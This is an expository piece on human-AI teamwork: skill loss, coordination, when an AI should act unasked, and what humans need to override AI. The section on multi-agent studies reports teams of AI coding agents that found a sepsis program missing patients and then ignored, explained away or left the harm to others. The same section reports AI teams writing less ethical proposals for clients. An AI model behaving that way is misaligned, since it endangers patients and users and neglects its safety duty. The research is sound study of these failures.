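The expected-value rule treats each member's ability as fixed, but people get worse at things they stop doing. If the robot makes slightly better sauces, the rule assigns it every sauce. A year later, the patron may no longer be able to rescue a sauce if the robot breaks down. Becker and Ayton worried similarly about captains who always monitor and never fly.

Whether the human should do some of the AI's tasks to stay in practice depends mainly on what happens when the AI fails. Suppose the AI's work is worth 8 points per task and a practised human's is worth 7. The human has to take over about once in 100 tasks, and without practice their work is worth only 2. Practice then gains 5 points once in 100 tasks, or 0.05 points per task. Giving the human every tenth task loses 0.1 points per task, so it isn't worthwhile. But if an unpractised human is likely to cause a disaster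 worth −50, practice gains about 0.57 points per task, far more than the 0.1 lost.

Giving tasks to the human for practice sacrifices more points as the AI improves. If the AI's work rises to 12 points per task, giving every tenth task to the human lowers the average by 0.5 points per task. People will therefore be most tempted to stop practising when the AI is at its best, and they may not notice their loss of skill until they have to take over. A simulator can reduce the lost points because mistakes there do no damage, but practice still takes time.

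People who stop doing a task may also become worse at supervising it. The experts in TasteVal knew to check whether an improvement was just luck, which researchers presumably learn by running experiments and being fooled by a few lucky results. Those who have only ever approved a model's experiments may not know to check. The risk is greatest for staff who join after the AI has taken over, because they may never acquire the judgement that experienced researchers lose only gradually.

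The rule also becomes less reliable, because it depends on an estimate of how well the human would do, and after a year without practice the patron's 10 points are only a guess. Periodically giving people some of the tasks back, and grading their results the same way as the AI's, would keep them in practice and show whether the right member still controls the domain.

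## How teammates coordinate with equal initiative

Under equal initiative, each member judges what the team needs and starts doing it, and the others adjust. This helps when work changes too fast for even a short handover. For example, a footballer who asked permission before chasing an opponent would arrive too late.

### A press and its cover

A football team can coordinate its defending without anyone giving an order. Suppose an opposing winger receives the ball near the touchline, facing away from the goal they are attacking. The nearest defender, the left-back, runs out to press, which means closing the winger down before they can turn. This leaves a gap behind the left-back, so the centre-back beside the gap moves across to cover it. The rest of the defence shifts the same way, and a midfielder drops into the space this opens in the middle.

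The cover works because the players share a goal, know each other's roles, have practised the pattern and can see each other move. A centre-back who watches only the ball may not notice that the left-back has gone. A new signing who hasn't practised with the team may run to the same gap as the centre-back and leave the middle open. Similarly, in ice hockey, a forward drops back into a defender's place when the defender moves up to keep the puck in the attacking zone.

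Researchers have measured this kind of coordination by tracking players' positions. In 2013 Ricardo Duarte and colleagues reported how closely players in a professional football match moved in step with their own team, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.89 along the length of the pitch and 0.73 across it. The players would have moved together to some extent even if they had ignored their teammates, because they were all following the same ball.

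Practice seems to improve coordination a little. Pedro Silva and colleagues followed two newly formed amateur teams through 13 practice matches over 15 weeks. Teammates became slightly quicker to adjust to each other's movements, but the researchers found no link between better coordination and shots, possession or winning the ball back. With only two teams to study, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

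Players have equal initiative mostly in deciding where to run in the next few seconds. The coach chooses the formation, a captain may tell the defence to hold its line, and the referee can stop play or send someone off.

### What teammates owe each other

Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate without being a team. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast them with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy and so take on commitments to one another. The theory of joint intentions specifies those commitments.

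Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) show in *On Acting Together* that two well-meaning drivers in a convoy can still separate because each misreads the other. Driver A is leading driver B home until B recognises the way, and each intends to continue as long as the other does. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. If A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and go off alone.

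Under the theory, a team is jointly committed to a goal p if three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true. That is, each believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on.
2. They mutually believe that they all want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, each member either works towards p or, having privately learned that it has ended in one of these ways, works to let the others know.

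The last condition prevents the misunderstandings in the convoy. B has to signal before leaving, so A can assume B is still following until B signals. Suppose the patron and the household robot are making a cream sauce together, and the robot discovers the cream has gone off. The robot can stop working, since the goal is now impossible, but it still has to tell the patron, who would otherwise keep chopping herbs for the sauce.

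Levesque and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that teammates' messages always get through eventually. If messages might not get through, a team could agree on an expiry time, after which everyone is free to give up. Cohen and Levesque argue that members accept the effort of communicating because it lets them share the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

Joint intentions explain when to speak, but a team also has to divide the work. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) addresses this with a theory called SharedPlans. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* summarises a complete shared plan as one in which the members agree on the steps, and some person or subgroup has a plan for each one. The others don't need to know how that step works, but they must believe that it can succeed and intend that it does. For example, the patron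 doesn't need to know how the robot keeps the sauce from separating, but shouldn't take the only whisk while the robot needs it.

Most plans are incomplete, and sometimes nobody has been assigned a step. The team members still intend that somebody will do it, so one of them may volunteer, or persuade or order someone else to do it.

Tambe built these ideas into STEAM, a program for teams of simulated agents, after earlier simulated helicopter pilots had failed in revealing ways:

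- The orders didn't assign anyone to scout ahead, so the whole company waited indefinitely at the holding point.
- A lone scout crashed into a hillside, and the others went on waiting for its report.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it.
- The commander broke off a battle and flew home alone, leaving the others behind.

Under STEAM, a pilot that learns a team task is finished or impossible is committed to telling the others, which addresses the detour and the abandoned company. If nobody can do a task, the team replans together, and a pilot can volunteer to scout. STEAM also weighs the drawbacks and risks of sending each message against the confusion that silence might cause.

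### The locker-room agreement

Teammates in a fast game may have no time to communicate. Stone and Veloso (1999) faced this problem in simulated robot football (*Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*). All 22 players shared one unreliable channel, and each could hear at most one message every 200 milliseconds. If everyone else talked as fast as possible, each player would hear only one in 42 messages.

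Stone and Veloso's solution was to settle as much as possible before the match, when the players could communicate freely. They call the result a locker-room agreement. It specifies the formations, the roles in each formation, the signals for changing formation and the format of messages. It also contains set-plays, which are prepared moves for recurring situations.

Roles belong to positions on the pitch, and different players can fill them. Each role has a home area and a larger maximum range. A defender who chases the ball beyond that range loses the role, and a teammate can take it over, much as the midfielder and centre-back cover for the left-back.

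The players may still disagree about which formation they are using. Each message includes the formation the sender believes is current and the time the team adopted it. A teammate with older information switches to that formation, while one with newer information replies with a correction. If the times are identical, the players follow an agreed ranking of roles, so even this team of equals uses a little hierarchy to break ties. Each player can be certain only of its own role, so Stone and Veloso designed the players to keep acting sensibly when their beliefs about teammates are out of date and never to wait for a reply.

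Their team reached the semi-finals of the 1997 RoboCup simulation competition, which had 29 entrants, and outscored its opponents 67–9 over six games. That record also depended on how well the players passed and shot, so we can't tell from it how much the agreement contributed.

Tambe blames the helicopter failures on coordination planned in advance. The plans covered particular situations, and the pilots had no general way to recover when something else happened. Stone and Veloso also rely on advance planning, but their locker-room agreement includes rules for changing roles and formations during play. A household could similarly agree on who covers for whom instead of listing every possible kitchen accident.

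### Avoiding collisions and gaps

Two members with equal initiative can both do the same task, or each can leave it to the other, as sometimes happened when the patron and the robot had to guess who would deal with a burning pan. They can do much better with a simple routine:

1. They agree beforehand that whoever is nearer goes first and that the patron goes if it's a tie.
2. When a pan catches fire, the nearer one says "mine" and moves towards it.
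3. The other sees this and does something useful that doesn't get in the way, such as fetching the lid.
4. If the nearer one hasn't moved after two seconds, the other says "mine" and goes.
5. Whoever dealt with the pan reports that the fire is out, or that it isn't and they need help.

Suppose each teammate independently notices a fire nine times in ten. If only the nearer one is responsible for acting, the pan burns unattended one time in ten. If the other steps in after two seconds, the pan burns unattended only when both miss the fire, or one time in 100. In the 9% of cases where only the second teammate notices, the fire burns for two extra seconds before that teammate acts. The two can still collide if the nearer one hesitates and then starts just as the other stops waiting, so they should speak as well as move.

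Stone and Veloso stagger replies in a similar way. When a player sends a question to the whole team, each teammate waits a different length of time before answering, depending on its number, so that the answers don't interfere with each other.

The routine settles only who acts first. The household also has to decide which tasks the robot may start unasked at all.

### Lessons from Overcooked and Hanabi

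AI researchers have often used two cooperative games to study coordination between people and machines. In Overcooked, the players share a kitchen and have to cook and deliver soup without getting in each other's way. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints, so good players develop conventions about what a hint means beyond its literal content.

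Many earlier agents learned these games by playing with copies of themselves, so both copies developed the same habits, however arbitrary. In Overcooked, two copies might always pass each other on the left. A person who steps the other way blocks the agent, which has had little practice at recovering. In Hanabi, the copies might use "this card is red" to mean "throw away your oldest card", but a human partner would think the hint was about red cards. Training rewards a convention because the other copy understands it, whether or not a stranger could guess it.

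In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that agents trained only with themselves in Overcooked did much worse with people than with their own copies. An agent trained with an imitation of human play did better with people. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed relabelling the colours in Hanabi differently for each copy of an agent during training. This prevents a private code such as "red means discard" from working, so the agents have to find conventions that don't depend on arbitrary labels.

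In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agents still practised with copies of themselves, but in a very large number of computer-generated layouts, and they became better at working with unfamiliar partners, including people. Practising in many layouts favours habits that are useful almost everywhere, such as staying out of the other cook's way, over habits that suit one kitchen but often fail in others. The result suggests that the earlier agents' trouble came partly from practising in too few kitchens, not only from practising with themselves.

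Today's language-model agents have learned from human writing and can explain in ordinary words what they are about to do, so private codes should be less of an obstacle for them than for these game players. But researchers found in 2026 that teams of such agents can understand each other and still leave an important job undone.

### How often researchers study equal teams

Most experiments on human-AI teams put one member in charge. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experimental studies from papers published before April 2025. One member led throughout in 29 of them (54%), several members led at once in 22 (41%), and leadership rotated in 3 (6%).

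Teammates can share leadership without having equal initiative. In one of the 22 studies, an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer each led their own part of a reconnaissance flight, which is closer to delegated domains. Only 7 of the 54 studies (13%) combined shared leadership with interchangeable roles. Several of these used Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football and either the human or the AI can go for the ball.

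Hughes and Habli classified both Overcooked studies in the sample as having a single leader. In one, the person tells the AI which part of the cooking to do. They classified the only Hanabi study as having rotating leadership, since the players take turns. So even studies of these well-known cooperative games often don't test equal initiative. The percentages are approximate, because one researcher classified the studies and the review covers only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. Still, anyone who wants to run a human-AI team on equal initiative has little direct evidence to guide them.

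### Diffusion of responsibility

People feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, an effect that psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom as another participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

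A group can still be safe even if each member is less likely to act, because there are more people who might. The other listeners in the experiment were recordings, but if five real listeners had each had a 31% chance of going for help, independently of one another, somebody would have gone 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as a lone listener.

The same arithmetic applies to checking for errors. If one agent working alone checks the finished work 90% of the time, a team of eight matches that rate if each member checks 25% of the time. If each member checks only 10% of the time, somebody checks 57% of the time. These figures assume that the members decide independently. Eight copies of one AI model may reason alike and all skip the check at the same times, so the extra members would add little protection.

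### One AI agent against a team of nine

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together, using teams with no human members. It followed up on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which reported that groups of individually well-behaved agents don't reliably behave as ethically as one agent.

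In the main experiments, either a single coding agent or a team of nine wrote a small program. The team had a manager, which divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, which couldn't message each other. This arrangement is closer to delegated domains than to equal initiative. But no coder's module covered the safety of the finished program, so one of the agents had to take the initiative to check it.

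One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no false alarms, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to compromise.

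Teams compromised more on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The other task was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is, or from how a team of the same model did on another task.

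Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. The table shows how many percentage points some of these changes added to the unchanged team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
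| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file to make the program safe. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out requirements for the whole system, before dividing up the work. The lead and document together were the most reliable. A lead alone was enough for most models on the sepsis task but made little difference to the news program.

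A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but spend far too much, so Srinivasan and colleagues aimed to match the single agent's behaviour rather than get the highest safety score. On the sepsis task, the lead and document together made teams somewhat more cautious than the single agent.

### Why a safety lead helped more than discussion

Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the agents' transcripts to find out what had gone wrong in the teams. The model recorded whether any agent had run the finished sepsis program on real data, seen that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than the single agent. When agents in a team saw the harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it for another agent to fix.

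The average gap on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility but not proof, because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each program's outcome, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to quote evidence for everything it recorded.

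On the news program, the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, an amount that could be chance, so something else must have caused most of it. Agents in the unchanged teams discovered the harm in only about 7% of runs there, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

Discussion gave the agents a way to mention problems, but it didn't settle who had to look for them or who could change another coder's work. In the group chat, the manager posted who was doing what, and the coders worked out how their modules fitted together. Discussion recovered 54 of the roughly 60 points lost on the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, but it didn't help at all with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's work was also unreliable, even when they had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

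In the version closest to equal initiative, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to fix any module. Each of the eight had much the same duty and permission as a safety lead, but could still leave that duty to the other seven, and the gap on the sepsis task didn't close.

The coders' reluctance to look beyond their modules has some value. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it saw fit could also do damage. Naming a lead lets one agent cross module boundaries for one purpose while the rest keep to their modules.

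Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams without a manager on a different kind of work, writing consulting proposals for ten clients. Some clients made ethically dubious requests, such as getting around sanctions. A flat team of eleven agents exchanged messages one to one, while a team of twelve had a partner who delegated through four managers. An AI judge rated each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7.

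When the instructions emphasised business, Opus 4.7 scored lower as a team than as a single agent, and the results didn't favour either a flat team or a hierarchy. Across all the available scores, the flat team was 0.81 points below the single agent and the hierarchy 0.95 below. However, the judge had no scores for many of the single agent's proposals. On the four clients with complete data, the hierarchy did better than the flat team, at 0.51 points below the single agent compared with 0.68. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single agent's.

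All of these agents were Claude models, and adding people might make the problem better or worse. The patron may go to bed assuming the robot has checked the burners, while the robot assumes the patron has. If they agree that the robot always does the last check, each can still start any other task in the kitchen without asking. They would still need to decide who can stop whom.

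## When an AI partner should act without being asked

A household can agree in advance that the robot checks the burners every night, but it can't list everything the robot might usefully do. Suppose the robot finds a pan on the counter with a little sauce left in it. The patron may want the pan washed or may be saving the sauce for tomorrow, and hasn't said which.

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine may take the next step. In the 1990s, the idea offered a way to settle a dispute about how computers should help people. According to the 1999 essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, some researchers wanted software agents that would sense what a user was doing and act automatically, while others wanted better tools for users to inspect and handle things themselves. Combining the two approaches required a rule for when software should act unasked.

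### Horvitz's threshold

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed such a rule. It considers four outcomes, because the machine can act or wait, and the person may or may not want the action. Suppose they have these values for the patron:

| | Patron wants the pan washed | Patron is saving the sauce |
|---|---|---|
| Robot washes the pan | 1 | 0 |
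| Robot waits | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that the patron wants the pan washed, washing it has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0. Waiting has an expected value of p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 0.8. The two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*, and the robot should act only if p is higher:

p* = L / (L + G)

L is the loss from acting instead of waiting when the action is unwanted, and G is the gain from doing so when it is wanted. Here L is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 and G is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so p* is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

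If the sauce took two days to make and washing it away has a value of −4, L rises to 4.8, G stays at 0.6, and p* rises to 4.8 / 5.4, or about 0.89. A robot that is 70% sure the patron wants the pan washed should wash away an ordinary sauce but leave the two-day one alone. Horvitz uses values between 0 and 1, but any scale works because the threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G.

The threshold p* also changes with the person's circumstances. It rises when they are concentrating on another task, because they lose more from an unwanted action, and falls when they are in a hurry, because they lose more if wanted help doesn't come. If the patron is rushing to cook for guests and finding the pan still dirty is worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, p* for the ordinary sauce falls from 0.57 to 0.47.

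Horvitz used this rule in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. It learned from about 1,000 sample messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. It also waited longer to offer help when a message was long, so the user had time to read it. Horvitz measured how long people read before they scheduled a meeting, but doesn't report whether LookOut saved them time overall.

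### When to ask first

Asking usually has a lower value than doing the right thing at once, but a higher value than doing the wrong thing. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 if the patron wants the pan washed and 0.6 if not. The expected values are then:

| Probability that the patron wants the pan washed | Wait | Ask | Wash away ordinary sauce | Wash away two-day sauce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
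| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

For the ordinary sauce, the robot should wait if the probability is below 0.29, ask if it is between 0.29 and 0.86, and wash the pan if it is above 0.86. For the two-day sauce, the upper threshold rises to 0.98, so the robot should ask before washing the pan unless it is almost certain.

A question may be more of a nuisance if the patron is on the phone. If the interruption loses more than an extra 0.2 points, asking about the ordinary sauce is never the best option. For the two-day sauce, the threshold is an extra 0.42 points. These figures assume a prompt answer. If the patron may be slow to reply, the robot also has to decide how long to wait before acting.

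A question is useful to a robot only if the answer could change what the robot does, as Tang, Cao and colleagues point out in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of AI that offers help unasked. If the robot can't wash anything until tomorrow, it has no reason to ask about it tonight. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this idea to language models. The model estimates how much each possible question would improve the result and weighs that against the time and effort the user would spend answering, instead of always asking a fixed number of questions.

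The robot might also find the answer without asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search records, ask a busy person or work on other parts of a task. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the patron wrote down a plan for the sauce, and each search has a 60% chance of finding the note if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance, because each failure makes it less likely that the note exists. After a few failures, the robot should stop searching and ask.

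An agent with other work may be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while the question waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. When several agents share one person, the best order for their questions depends on all the waiting tasks, so no agent can work it out alone. Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The simulation gave the agents the true probability that they would find an answer themselves, which real agents would have to estimate.

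### What the AI has to estimate

To apply Horvitz's rule, an AI has to estimate how likely the person is to want the action, how much an interruption would bother them, and whether anyone could undo the result. It may be overconfident about any of these.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the patron wants the pan washed, but is right in only 80% of such cases. If the choice is between washing and waiting, this overconfidence does no harm with the ordinary sauce, because washing is still worth 0.8 points on average and waiting only 0.48. With the two-day sauce, washing is worth nothing on average, 0.48 points less than waiting. A developer can check for overconfidence by comparing the AI's stated probabilities with how often it is right.

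Misjudging whether an action can be undone may be worse. If the robot mistakes the two-day sauce for an ordinary one, its threshold for washing the pan is 57% instead of 89%. If it then correctly estimates the probability at 70%, it washes the pan, which has an expected value of −0.5, when waiting would have been worth 0.52.

Experience doesn't reliably correct these mistakes. Tang and colleagues point out that an AI can see when a person rejects its help, but if it stays silent it may never learn that the person needed help. They also warn that predicting a problem is different from knowing how to improve the outcome. An AI may identify most attempts that are likely to fail and still lower the overall success rate, because its interventions can spoil attempts that would have succeeded.

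Horvitz's formula alone would allow almost any action if the expected gain were large enough. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit. Their framework first excludes actions that the AI has no permission to take or that carry too high a risk of severe harm, and only then compares the values of the rest. If the patron has told the robot never to touch a certain copper pan, the robot must leave it dirty even if it is 99.9% sure the patron would be pleased to have it cleaned, though it may still ask. The patron's acceptance of similar help yesterday doesn't count as permission.

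### Experiments with proactive assistants

Most recent experiments on AI that takes the initiative involve programming. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked 65 students to extend small programs or work with unfamiliar software packages. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three assistants that also made suggestions without being asked. All three raised the share of automated tests that the students' programs passed, by 12% to 18%. However, the assistants could see the students' code and the chatbot couldn't, so some of the gain may have come from better information rather than initiative.

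Students disliked frequent interruptions even when their results improved. Two of the assistants waited 20 seconds before making suggestions and showed three at a time; 90% of one's users and 80% of the other's preferred the assistant to the chatbot. The third assistant waited only 5 seconds and showed five suggestions at a time. It improved test results about as much as one of the other two, but only 47% of its users preferred it to the chatbot.

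In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers each completed three short tasks, using a different version of an assistant for each. The first version acted only on requests. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but had a visible cursor and attached its conversations to the relevant code.

| | Requests only | Takes initiative | Takes initiative, with visible cursor |
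|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to interpret a response (seconds) | 34.5 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| Disruption felt (1 to 7) | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

The tasks took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions. When the AI acted without being asked, participants interpreted each response faster but felt that the work was more disrupted. The visible cursor may have helped, but the differences between the two proactive versions could be due to chance.

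Pu and colleagues recorded 398 unrequested interventions. The programmers engaged with 53% of them, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Some of the disruption came from bad estimates of the kind that Horvitz's rule depends on. The designers had assumed that programmers who stopped typing had attention to spare, but many were thinking hard. The assistant also treated comments in the code as requests for help, although some were programmers' notes to themselves.

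Six of the 18 programmers worried about relying too much on the AI and losing control. One described "fighting against the AI" over how to plan the program. Another said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt." Others didn't mind, and one pointed out that many people modify code in industry anyway.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of 15 professional developers over five days of their normal work. An AI assistant made 229 offers to help improve their code. The developers took up 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed their code (recorded a finished set of changes), but only 31% of those that came after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejection, which one developer said felt "like advertisement". These results suggest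 that an AI should wait for a natural break in the work, though a rejected edit may also mean that the developer doesn't trust the AI's next idea.

On average, the developers took 45 seconds to respond to code from an unrequested suggestion and 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. But people may start conversations about harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that the assistant's initiative saved time. About two-thirds of the developers thought the assistant helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated its suggestions as reliable.

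*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) tests a system in which a user and an AI agent plan a research task together. The agent proposes steps in a shared document, and the user can edit them and assign each to either partner. They can revise the plan after seeing the first results. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers found the system easier to steer than a chat assistant and about as easy to use. Seven researchers also used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly. Once a step is assigned to the agent, it doesn't have to guess whether the user wants that step done.

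An AI can also vary how much initiative it takes. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 50 people sorted deliveries with a robot in a simulated office. Teams performed best when the robot adjusted its autonomy to the situation instead of keeping to one level. The researchers wrote the adjustment rules specifically for this game, so the rules may not work elsewhere.

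People may also resent good help because it seems to question their competence. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) ran two written-scenario experiments with 761 and 571 participants. Help that came before they asked for it made participants feel more threatened and less willing to accept it. These participants only imagined the help, whereas most of the students who used the calmer programming assistants liked them. The resentment might fade with use, but there is little evidence either way. Tang and colleagues compared 13 representative studies and datasets, and none tracked how individuals fared over the long term.

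### Planning for the next interruption

Horvitz's basic rule applies to one decision at a time. But if an AI keeps asking unimportant questions, people may not answer the important one. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026, AAMAS) therefore treats initiative as a planning problem.

Their model is a Markov decision process, like the planner in the Electric Elves. The robot's description of the current situation includes the state of the task, who has the initiative, how responsive the human is likely to be, and whether work is going normally or recovering from a problem. To compare acting, asking for confirmation and delaying, the robot predicts how each would affect the task and the human's later engagement.

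Suppose asking the patron about a garnish would gain 0.1 points now but reduce the chance of an answer to the next question from 90% to 80%. If the next question is whether a guest is allergic to nuts, and an answer is worth 5 points, the robot loses 0.5 points on average by asking about the garnish. A robot that considers only the first question would ask it, while one that plans ahead would keep quiet. If there were only a 10% chance of needing the second question, the expected loss would fall to 0.05 points, and the robot should ask about the garnish.

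Shekhar and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a snowy bridge. A human must steer it across remotely, even if the robot estimates that a different choice would be more efficient. With their approach, the robot could plan its earlier requests so that the operator is still paying attention when it reaches the bridge.

The paper describes the model for one human and one AI, and leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version. It therefore doesn't show how much better the planner would do than a simple threshold. The planner also needs an estimate of how each interruption changes the person's later behaviour, and the AI could get that wrong too.

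### Unrequested action or proposals only

Supporters of unrequested action argue that people can't ask for help with something they haven't noticed. In the simulated office, players couldn't see behind them, so they could miss the doorbell and lose a delivery unless the robot responded. One developer in the field study didn't realise that loading a file might cause an error until the assistant pointed it out. A proposal is enough for a problem like that, but if a dishcloth is lying against a burner, the robot may have to move it before the patron has time to reply.

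Others would let an AI make proposals but leave every action to a person. A mistaken proposal takes up the person's attention but changes nothing else. People who make the changes themselves may also understand them better. Several programmers in Pu and colleagues' experiment worried that they no longer understood their code well enough to maintain it.

An AI that can only make proposals can still interrupt people. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, the AI changed no code until the developer agreed, but developers still dismissed most of the offers that came at a bad moment. Requiring approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) argues that people who see only an agent's next step can't judge its later consequences, so their corrections tend to be short-sighted.

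People may also choose to stop approving every action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data from the coding agent Claude Code. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than less experienced ones, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have found it easier to interrupt when something went wrong than to approve each action, though the data don't show whether they caught more mistakes this way.

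The two sides have less to disagree about if the AI takes only reversible actions unasked. The robot could put the leftover sauce in a container in the fridge and then wash the pan. Suppose this is worth 0.9 if the patron didn't want the sauce and has to throw it away later, and 0.7 if the patron did want it and has to look for it. Then L is 0.1 and G is 0.5, so p* falls to 0.17, even for the two-day sauce. With these values, saving the sauce is also better than asking, unless the robot is certain that the patron doesn't want it.

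Tang and colleagues recommend separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, communicating with outsiders and making irreversible commitments. A household could let an AI do the first three without being asked and require approval for the other two. A coding agent could prepare a change in a separate copy of a program but leave the working version alone until someone approves the change.

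This compromise resolves only part of the disagreement. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, programmers could undo the assistant's edits, but many still felt interrupted, and some felt less in control. Some useful emergency actions can't be undone. Using a fire extinguisher on a burning pan ruins the dinner, but the patron would probably want the robot to do it, so the household should give permission in advance.

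A reversible action may not stay reversible for long. If the robot puts the sauce in the fridge without telling anyone, the patron may find it only after it has spoiled. The robot should report what it has done while the patron still has time to undo it.

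## What a human needs in order to override an AI

Suppose the robot is reducing a sauce while the patron reads in the next room, and the sauce is about to burn. To stop the robot in time, the patron needs four things:

1. information that the sauce is about to burn
2. enough time to reach the stove
3. recognised authority, so that the robot doesn't turn the heat back up
4. a working means to intervene, such as a knob that lowers the flame whatever the robot is doing

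Leite Neves da Luz names the same four conditions in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, a legal analysis of rules for autonomous ships. The paper warns of a "capability gap", where someone is responsible for a ship but lacks what they need to control it.

A supervisor who lacks one of these can fail even with the others. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had full authority to take over and a working brake and steering wheel. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but sounded no alert until the last fifth of a second. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber for doing too little to keep its operators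 attentive.

### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which sets rules for ships that navigate themselves or are controlled from shore. The code took effect on 1 July. It is voluntary for now, so its provisions describe what governments and companies "should" do. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

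Under the Code, every such ship has a human master with the means to intervene, even when the ship is steering itself. The master can work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. The master also keeps the overriding authority that masters have on conventional ships. Several masters may command the ship during a voyage, but only one at a time.

If a master in Oslo hands a ship over to a master in Singapore, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility. Only one place can control the ship at any moment, and the ship must not be without control during the transfer. Both the ship and the centre must show clearly which place has control. The Code doesn't set a minimum handover time, which makes sense because a master needs longer in a crowded strait than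 in open ocean.

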